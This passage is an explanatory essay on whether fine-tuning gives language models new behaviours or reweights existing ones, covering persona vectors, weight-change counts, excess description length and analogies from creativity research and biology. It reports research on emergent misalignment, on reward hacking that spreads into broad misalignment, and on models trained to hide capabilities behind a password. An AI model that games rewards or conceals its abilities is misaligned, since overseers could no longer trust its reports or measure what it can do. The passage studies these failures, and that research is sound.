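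The word "refines" allows some novelty, because refining a character changes it, whereas selection changes only how much weight each character gets. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that post-training can teach new abilities, such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no character from pretraining knows. They describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the format. On their account, the Assistant is new if a persona includes abilities, but it may be old if a persona includes only traits and values. They also discuss the stricter view that fine-tuning only conditions the base model's predictions on new evidence, and they judge it somewhat too strong.

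### Narrow training, broad change

The most discussed evidence comes from an experiment much like the example above, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. This spread of harmful behavior from narrow training is known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared.

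Training on harmless material can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states.

The selection view is better at predicting which other traits fine-tuning will bring out than how often they'll appear. After 6,000 examples, Bayes' rule would give the malicious character in the table practically all the probability, yet the real model misbehaved in at most a fifth of its answers. A defender of the view could add a fourth character who inserts flaws as often as the malicious one but is otherwise decent. No number of coding examples can distinguish these two, so their relative probabilities would stay the same as before fine-tuning, and the rate of misbehavior would depend on those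 probabilities, which nobody has measured.

The contrast with the security course also doesn't always recur. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Misalignment was weak in both groups, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

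A more demanding test changes the base model's training data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned more broadly. The broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents, written like pretraining text, that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character. The selection view predicts this, because the cheating is no longer evidence of a bad character. The claim that every character already exists in the model is compatible with the misalignment either disappearing or persisting.

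### Persona features and persona vectors

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers might find traces of that character in the model before fine-tuning. They look in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

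They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model to see which produced misaligned answers. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed it. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

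This is good evidence that fine-tuning drew on something the pretrained model already had, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also added something. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding a feature that pretraining never produced.

The change was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 140 examples of secure code, in 35 steps of four. Only 0.1 percent of its answers then counted as misaligned, so the model could clearly still return to its earlier persona. But if training worked exactly like Bayes' rule, each secure example would have had to count about 43 times as much as each insecure one to offset them.

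Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool, persona vectors, in 2025. As Lambert explains, researchers start from a description of a trait, average the activations from answers that show it and from answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy account for shifts from both prompts and training. This suggests that fine-tuning moves a model in directions that a prompt could already move it.

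Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and derived directions from the differences in its activations. Removing those directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the derived directions to the model before this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

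The directions existed before the harmful training, but Nadaf acknowledges that they may not date from pretraining, since the model had already been through post-training. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the procedure may have taken away its ability to represent any bad character. Removing them only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so training may also have built other routes to it.

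Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for the origin of such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. But a relevant subject wasn't enough for text to induce misalignment, and the structure or phrasing of the responses also mattered. These stories may therefore be only part of the explanation.

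### The case for a new character

The assistant that a company sells may still be a new character, whatever happens when a chat model turns bad. No novel or forum from 2015 contains anyone who answers millions of strangers at once, knows some law and some chemistry, politely declines to help with weapons and forgets each conversation afterward. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes post-training meant to build traits, values and manner into the model's weights, which sounds more like creating a character than selecting an existing one.

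Marks and colleagues accept much of this. They list traits that seldom appear in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and they recommend adding stories about characters with these traits to the training data. They describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, which post-training then draws out. If developers have to write the character first, the model did not learn it from existing text.

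They also report a result that is hard to explain as the selection of a single character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water, and had the model continue the user's words. It chose the side that led to the exercise 88 percent of the time and the other side 1 percent. The base model stayed near even odds across many versions of this test. Post-training had changed what the model wrote as the user, although the Assistant's preferences may simply have carried over to other characters.

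Later models are trained on text about earlier assistants, so the same persona can be new relative to one base model but not to its successor. Training text from 2020 had few examples of a polite AI that refuses some requests, while text from 2026 has a great many. Even the early pretrained models could produce something like an assistant, since developers in 2021 got a rudimentary one by putting fourteen sample conversations in a model's prompt.

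Fine-tuning may also damage the characters a model can already play. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four model families answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on the scale in 73 percent of its answers, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code. The same character's answers also became less consistent when questions were repeated, though training on secure code produced much of that inconsistency too.

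When the misaligned models answered as themselves, most rated nearly all moral concerns as important, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when told to play a toxic character. The misaligned models therefore match none of the villains that Costa and Vicente tried. This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning only selects an existing persona, but it hardly shows a new one, because the models seem mainly to have lost distinctions between characters.

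### Few traits or full profiles

Whether a persona is old depends heavily on how many traits its description includes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and compared the activations. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 axes accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The main axis ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. Only one model had a base version available, and that version had nearly identical axes when it processed the same answers.

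Described by its position on a few such axes, the Assistant is a familiar type. But more detail makes almost any persona new. Suppose the pretraining text contains a million distinct characters, and sort them by profile:

| Description of a persona | Possible profiles | Largest share that a million characters can fill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 axes, three levels each | 81 | All |
| The Big Five personality traits, three levels each | 243 | All |
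| 19 axes, three levels each | 1.16 billion | 0.09% |
| 240 traits, each present or absent | $1.8 \times 10^{72}$ | Practically none |

Real traits cluster, so many characters share some profiles while other profiles have none, even in the top rows. But any reasonable correction for this would leave the overall pattern intact. This is the same argument as the one over combinations of skills, with traits in place of skills.

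The misaligned models that Wang and colleagues studied can be seen as having either an old persona or new ones. The toxic persona feature became more active in all of them, so judged by that feature alone, they share an old persona. But when the researchers scored several kinds of misconduct separately, each training set produced its own profile, and no profile matched the effect of any single feature. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Even the "evil" trait can be divided further. Marks and colleagues report that its persona vector breaks down into features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

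### Testing a mixture

A persona needs more than a unique profile to count as new, because every human being has a unique profile. A better test is whether the base model can adopt the persona. Researchers could describe the persona to the base model, or show it sample conversations, and then compare it with the fine-tuned model on questions that neither the samples nor the training covered. If the base model behaves the same way after a modest number of prompts, the persona was already accessible. Failure would be weaker evidence that the persona is new, as it is with skills.

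Another test is whether training a model on some of a persona's traits also produces the others. If an assistant is candid, patient, funny and unbothered by being switched off, developers could train a fresh copy of its base model only on candor and patience. If the copy also becomes funny and unbothered by being switched off, the base model already linked the four traits as parts of one character. If developers have to train each trait separately, they are combining traits that the base model didn't already group together.

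An assembled mixture may still be four separate habits. The selection view doesn't predict how coherent a fine-tuned persona will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, so researchers would have to test it, perhaps by training the finished assistant to be impatient and seeing whether its candor and calm also decline. If they do, and the same training doesn't affect those traits in a model that never learned the mixture, then fine-tuning has joined the traits into a character that the base model didn't have.

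## Can measurements of weights, activations or information settle what is new?

Researchers can also look for new behavior without sorting outputs, by counting the weights that training changed, comparing the model's internal activity before and after training, or measuring how much information the training had to supply. Each method can reveal things that sampling can't, but researchers must still decide what counts as one behavior. Counting weights comes closest to avoiding that decision, but it reveals the least about behavior.

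### How many weights RL changes

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models with their versions from before RL, which they take to include training on preference pairs. RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 percent of its base model's weights through more than 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

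The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They trained a model fully, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the same starting model with all the other weights frozen. The second model scored 72.2 percent on MATH500, against 69.8 percent for the first, and the two ended up with nearly identical weights.

The share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged seems to depend mainly on the training text, so keeping four fifths of them does not show that a model has kept its old set of abilities. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own answers, left 91 percent of one model's weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent. *RL's Razor* found a similar pattern in forgetting.

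Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared GRPO and SFT more directly by training the same model on the same math problems with each method. GRPO brought small gains in math, while SFT brought larger gains but did more damage elsewhere. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key weights, which control how the model relates one token to another. SFT made larger changes overall and altered more of the middle layers' MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately.

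According to the paper's subtitle, GRPO amplifies existing capabilities and SFT replaces them. To connect the weights to the capabilities, the researchers froze parts of the model during training and checked whether this protected its performance on knowledge tests. Freezing helped on one benchmark and hurt on others, and they call the result inconclusive.

### When a weight counts as changed

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. A stored weight of 0.0156 has to grow by about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next available value. At a typical learning rate for RL, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored number changes only after around 20 steps in the same direction.

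Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show that rounding can hide most changes to a model's weights. In their runs, about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model and finds that more than 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights changed between updates, but fewer than 1 percent of the bfloat16 weights did.

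These figures cover single updates, and more weights change over a full run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the changes over whole runs because they thought Mukherjee and colleagues' test was unreliable. That test treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.0005, neighboring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000004 apart, so a weight could move two places and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted any change in the stored value:

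| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT on a mixture of subjects | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on math | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, first version | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on math | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on math | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on math | 91.7% |

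RL changes fewer weights than SFT, but ProRL, a long RL run that people cite as evidence of new abilities, changed more than 60 percent of the model's weights. Small changes have more time to add up in a longer run, so this figure doesn't show that the abilities were new.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving performance. The share of weights that change therefore depends heavily on the precision at which they are stored. Outputs present the same difficulty, because describing them more finely also shows more change.

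Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights RL changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58 percent of the weights changed by either run in any pair were changed by both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest effects, while SFT concentrated on them. But the overlap between runs disappeared when the researchers rotated the starting model's matrices in a way that kept its outputs exactly the same. So which weights RL changes depends partly on how the network happens to encode its function.

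Rank, another measure of the size of a change, has a similar weakness. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's changes had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, which suggests a very complicated change. But rank counts a negligible direction as fully as a strong one. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has rank 1, but}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.001&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has rank 2,}$$

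even though the second direction is about 4,000 times weaker than the first. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which RL that could add only a rank-1 change to each matrix matched RL on all the weights. A change can have nearly full rank when a much simpler one would have worked as well.

### Small changes with large effects

Even a perfect count of changed weights couldn't show whether a behavior is new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95 percent. By comparison, 5 percent of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights.

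The paper interprets its small sets of weights as a way to reach knowledge the model already has. But in principle, a small change could create a new combination of skills. Suppose one part of a network computes $f$, another computes $g$, and the only link from the first to the second has a weight of zero. Raising that weight could let the network compute $g(f(x))$, which it could not do before. Real networks probably don't store functions this neatly, but the example shows why a small change in weights doesn't imply a small change in ability.

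A programmer could also move almost every weight without changing any output by shuffling the units within a layer together with their connections, since the order of the units is arbitrary.

Weight measurements show that separate RL runs from one model tend to change the same places, which sampling can't show. They also don't require choosing prompts or tasks. But to find out what any of those changes does, a researcher has to choose some prompts and run the model.

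### Comparing features

Activations are closer to behavior than weights are. The persona studies used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in activations, and a crosscoder extends that method to two models. Researchers give the base and fine-tuned models the same text and train the crosscoder to describe both sets of activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has two vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activations. A feature whose vector is close to zero for the base model and large for the fine-tuned model may be something that fine-tuning added.

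A crosscoder is usually trained with a penalty for every feature it uses, to keep its descriptions short. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that this penalty can make a concept look exclusive to a chat model when the base model has it too. Whether a feature is exclusive to one model can also depend on how many features the crosscoder lists. A short list might have one feature for checking an answer, which both models share. A longer list might split it into checking by substitution and checking by estimation, and one of those could be exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

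*Capsule Lens* starts from concepts that people define rather than a learned list. A concept is a yes-or-no label on a dataset, such as whether a token refers to division. The method finds the average direction of the activation vectors for 50 positive examples, then records their lengths and how far they spread from that direction. These numbers define a region, called a capsule. Fitting a new capsule after each stage of training shows whether the region has turned, widened or narrowed.

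In models trained with RL on checkable problems, the regions of a few concepts became tighter at particular layers, while most hardly moved. We would expect this if RL mostly worked with existing concepts, but the regions are loose. For math concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a concept's region, or capsule, contained about 93 percent of new positive examples but also roughly 60 percent of negative ones, judging by the average score for separating the two. A region this broad could stay the same while the model learned a useful distinction inside it. Because researchers have to define the concepts first, the method also can't discover concepts they didn't include.

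### Steering a base model

Researchers can also intervene in the base model's activations to test whether it can then reason like a fine-tuned one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning of fine-tuned models into types of behavior. For each type, they found a vector that produces the behavior when added to the base model's activations. As the base model worked on a problem, the fine-tuned model's activations determined which vector to add and when.

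This hybrid closed up to 91 percent of the gap between base and fine-tuned models on two math benchmarks. It steered only 12 percent of the tokens and left the base model's weights unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out the individual steps. Sampling alone couldn't show this, because the base model seldom takes the right step at the right moment without help.

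But the fine-tuned model determined when the hybrid took each reasoning step. The base model could already perform the steps, so whether the behavior came from the fine-tuned model depends on whether "behavior" means the steps or their timing. The same question arose with the arithmetic models that learned to choose forward or backward reasoning to suit the problem.

A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret, because the model may still have the capability. *The Elicitation Game* tests models that researchers trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Steering failed to bring out capabilities the models were known to have, and on a programming task only fine-tuning brought out the best-hidden one.

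### Counting the information that training supplies

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb from its training examples. A few bits should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but the examples have to supply any ability it lacks.

They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and will train them in exactly the same way. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so that an answer with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer to which the model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits. Both then train on that answer and go on to the next. As the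 models improve, the answers take fewer bits to send.

Some of those bits would be necessary even with the final model, because its predictions still aren't perfect. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits per answer with the final model on new questions from the same source. The difference is the information that the model learned from the examples and can use elsewhere. If the answers are random, the final model predicts new ones no better than the first model, so the EDL should be about zero however long training lasts.

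### A worked example

Donoway and colleagues illustrate teaching with a task that has many separate facts to learn, and elicitation with a model that already has several rules and only has to identify which one applies. Both can be tried on the same quiz, in which each of 100 invented words belongs to one of 16 numbered categories and every question asks for the category of a randomly chosen word.

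The first model initially has not learned any word's category, so the category of a new word takes 4 bits to encode. Once a word has appeared, the model predicts its category perfectly. After $n$ questions, the expected share of words that have not appeared is $0.99^n$.

The second model already encodes every word's category, but the quiz has shifted all the category numbers by the same unknown amount. With a shift of 3, category 5 becomes 8 and category 15 wraps around to 2. Before training, the model assigns equal probability to all 16 possible shifts, so its loss on the first answer is also 4 bits. That answer reveals the shift, and the model then gets everything right.

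| Examples | Bits sent, first model | Bits per new answer, first model | Total EDL, first model | EDL per example, first model | EDL per example, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 3.62 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 253.6 | 1.46 | 107.2 | 1.07 | 0.04 |
| 180 | 334.5 | 0.66 | 216.5 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 400.0 | Under 0.001 | 399.8 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

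After 100 examples, Alice has sent the first model 253.6 bits. Sending it 100 new answers would still take about 1.46 bits each, or 146.4 bits, and subtracting this from 253.6 gives an EDL of 107.2 bits. With more examples, the total approaches 400 bits, or 4 bits for each of the 100 words. The second model's total is 4 bits from the first example onward.

For the first model, the amount per example rises until about 180 examples and then falls, while for the second it falls throughout. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as the signature of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. They warn that learning the answer format can obscure this pattern, so they recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

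Before training, repeated sampling on single questions can't distinguish these two models, because each has a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly and their pass@k curves are therefore the same. A prompt with one solved example would reveal the difference. But prompting fails to elicit some real abilities, and for those EDL provides information that sampling doesn't.

### Experiments with EDL

*Bits That Count* reports experiments with several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. A model needed orders of magnitude less information to reach similar performance when it already had the relevant knowledge. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large share of the model's best performance.

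The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues controlled what the model knew. They first taught it a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then trained it on the target task. This earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero.

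They also tested forms of fine-tuning that save memory by training only a small set of weights. These did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the model had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation, or more than 1 bit for teaching. The researchers have no theory that explains these thresholds. But because the thresholds differ, the number of trained weights alone can't separate elicitation from teaching.

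### The choice of task

EDL depends on which questions the task includes. Suppose the quiz from the worked example covers only one word instead of 100. The first model then learns everything it needs from one example, with an EDL of 4 bits, and its EDL per example falls from then on, exactly as the second model's does. EDL therefore doesn't distinguish teaching a single fact from eliciting one. The difference appears only when the task is broad enough for existing knowledge to reduce what the model must learn across many questions.

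The measured gain also depends on the mix of test questions. If a model learns a rule that saves 10 bits on 1 percent of the questions, the average saving is only 0.1 bits per question. A dangerous skill that applies to few questions could therefore look like a negligible gain on a broad test and a large one on a narrow test. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and that it measures better prediction without showing how the model achieves it. EDL therefore doesn't distinguish a new strategy from an old one that has become more reliable.

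The method also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, while much of the dispute over reweighting is about RL. In RL, Alice has no set of answers to send, because the model generates its own. Donoway and colleagues say extending EDL to RL needs further work.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about length

An older version of the reweighting thesis holds that fine-tuning has to supply very little. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Lin and colleagues found that the tokens changed by fine-tuning are often stylistic, which fits this view.

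"Superficial" is vague, and so is a count of examples, since one example can be a word or a long essay. A more exact measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task, where the program can use the base model without counting it toward that length. The program might contain a prompt, a list of weight changes, or training examples with code to train on them. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that for most tasks the program is short compared with one that has to work without the base model.

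In the quiz, the second model needs only the 4-bit shift and a little code, while the first needs a 400-bit list of categories. If a score of about one half is enough, the list can be half as long. The number of bits needed therefore depends on the target score as well as the task.

The experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggest how short such programs can be. If each changed weight takes 16 bits and a short formula generates the random positions, 100 weights take 200 bytes and 10,000 take 20 kilobytes. In the best cases, changing 100 weights recovered half the gap, which corresponds to 200 bytes plus some fixed code.

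These are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. Perez, Kiela and Cho point out in *Rissanen Data Analysis* that no general procedure can compute the minimum length. They estimate it from the number of bits needed to send the answers, much as Alice does.

A short program can run a very large computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from a randomly initialized network and the rules of chess, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules and training code are very short compared with the resulting network. Judged by program length alone, superhuman chess would therefore count as almost present in the random network, though hardly anyone would call AlphaZero's training the eliciting of an existing ability. RL on checkable problems raises the same difficulty, because the code that checks an answer may be only a few lines long. A limit on computing time would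 exclude such cases, but whether an ability counts as new would then depend on that limit, just as it depends on the number of attempts in pass@k.

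## How should the level of description be chosen?

Researchers who count weights, activations or bits must still decide what to treat as one behavior. People in other fields faced the same decision when they asked whether an idea, a robot's route or an animal's limb was new. Their attempts suggest some rules for choosing a level of description.

### New to the person and new to history

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and gives "novel" two meanings. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is one that nobody had before. If a child notices that 1, 1+3 and 1+3+5 are all square numbers, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because the ancient Greeks knew the pattern.

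The reweighting thesis is about what is new to the base model, just as P-creativity is about what is new to a person. A proof can appear in many textbooks and still be new to a base model that never produces it.

Boden also describes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas, as Shakespeare did when he described sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. Exploratory creativity means searching within the rules of a style of thinking. Transformational creativity means changing or dropping one of those rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when the accepted rule allowed only open strings.

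She concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The merged steps in the rewriting game of Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this difficulty. In the pretraining data, there was always one change per line, and after RL the model made several at once. Readers could call this either a transformation of the game or a small adjustment to a familiar procedure. In a language model the rules are also only tendencies, since the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. A transformation can then only mean that the model now often breaks a rule it used to follow almost always.

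### Robots in a maze

In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with random changes and repeats. Normally "best" means closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, rewarded candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones instead, a method they call novelty search. Their candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The novelty of robot $x$ was

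$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ robots, from the current population and an archive of past ones, whose behavior is most similar. The program can't run until somebody defines the distance, and with it what counts as behavior. In the main experiment, behavior meant the robot's final position, and the route didn't matter.

Suppose the goal is at (6, 4). Robot A is at (4, 0) halfway through its run and finishes at (4, 4). Robot B is at (0, 4) halfway and also finishes at (4, 4). Robot C follows A's route but stops at (4, 3). Robot D is at (4, 0) halfway and finishes at (8, 4), on the far side of the goal. Their squared distances from A depend on the definition:

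| What counts as the behavior | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal at the end | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Final position | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Positions halfway and at the end | 32 | 1 | 16 |

By final position, B has done nothing that A hadn't done. By route, B is the most original of the three.

Lehman and Stanley tried several definitions on a maze with dead ends near the goal:

| What the program rewarded | Result on the hard maze |
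|---|---|
| Getting close to the goal | Solved in 3 of 40 runs |
| A new final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average |
| A new route, recorded at up to 200 moments | Solved consistently, with no significant slowdown |
| A new final square on a 4-by-4 grid | Solved after about 117,000 trials on average |
| A new distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

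The amount of detail mattered little. The program solved the maze whether it distinguished 16 behaviors or described each one with 400 numbers. Sorting robots by their distance from the goal did much more harm, because it treated robots in different corridors as the same. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviors is harmful when it hides the intermediate behaviors that lead to a solution, and that it is probably better to ignore differences irrelevant to the goal.

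Pass@k resembles the last row of the table. It sorts answers only into right and wrong, so a wild guess and a sound method with one arithmetic slip both count as failures. That is enough to find out which problems a model can solve today, but a researcher who wants to know what further training could build on needs a description that separates the two failures.

New behavior can also be useless. When the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

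### Fins and fingers

Biologists have argued for decades about whether a rearrangement of old parts is an evolutionary novelty. Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner proposed in 1991 that a structure is novel if it is not homologous to any structure in the ancestral species or to any other structure in the same organism. Two structures are homologous if they derive from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a human arm and a whale's flipper do. By this definition, an enlarged tooth or an extra rib is not a novelty.

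Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. LibreTexts' *What is an Evolutionary Novelty?* gives the example of a bat's wing, which can be described as a new membranous wing or as a long forelimb with extra skin. *Evolutionary novelty and the evo devo synthesis* gives two definitions of novelty. Mary Jane West-Eberhard's requires only that a trait be new in composition or in the context where it appears, while Müller's, from 1990, requires a qualitatively new structure with a discontinuous origin. A new combination of old skills could easily meet West-Eberhard's definition but not Müller's.

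Whether a trait counts as new also depends on how many ancestors biologists have found. Hall and Kerney (2011), in *Levels of Biological Organization and the Origin of Novelty*, give the example of the wrist and fingers, which biologists had long considered new to four-limbed animals. The fossil fish *Tiktaalik*, described in 2006, had counterparts of the wrist bones. In 2008, a scan of another fossil fish, *Panderichthys*, revealed bones that could be precursors of fingers. Biologists also found in lungfish a pattern of gene activity that they had linked to the origin of the hand. Each discovery made the hand look less new, although the hand itself had not changed. Similarly, sampling a base model more times can overturn a claim that a fine-tuned model's behavior is new.

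Hall and Kerney conclude that whether something is novel depends on the level of organization. At the molecular level, they count only genes acquired from another species as novel information, because copied or rearranged genes have precursors. Copied and rearranged genes can still produce novel bodies.

Brigandt and Love argue in *Conceptualizing Evolutionary Novelty* that biologists can't settle such disputes by looking at the underlying mechanism, because someone must still decide how much change makes a developmental process new. Even structures that look entirely new have precursors among tissues, cells or patterns of gene activity. Definitions of novelty also serve different research interests. Sean Rice, for example, counts a trait as novel once it has enough heritable variation to evolve, so a trait can become novel without changing its form.

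Brigandt and Love therefore suggest that biologists use the concept mainly to set an agenda of connected questions about how a structure arose, what it developed from and what role selection played, rather than to sort traits into novel and not novel. The equivalent questions about fine-tuning would be which parts the base model had, how often it put them together and what the training rewarded. This is good advice for research, but a developer deciding whether a fine-tuned model needs a fresh round of safety tests still has to answer yes or no.

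### Kinds made to order

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same evidence can support conflicting predictions, depending on the categories used to describe it. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue.

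Banning complicated definitions doesn't solve the problem. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which swaps the colors. To someone who grew up with these two words, "green" is the complicated one, because defining it in terms of them requires a date. His answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions.

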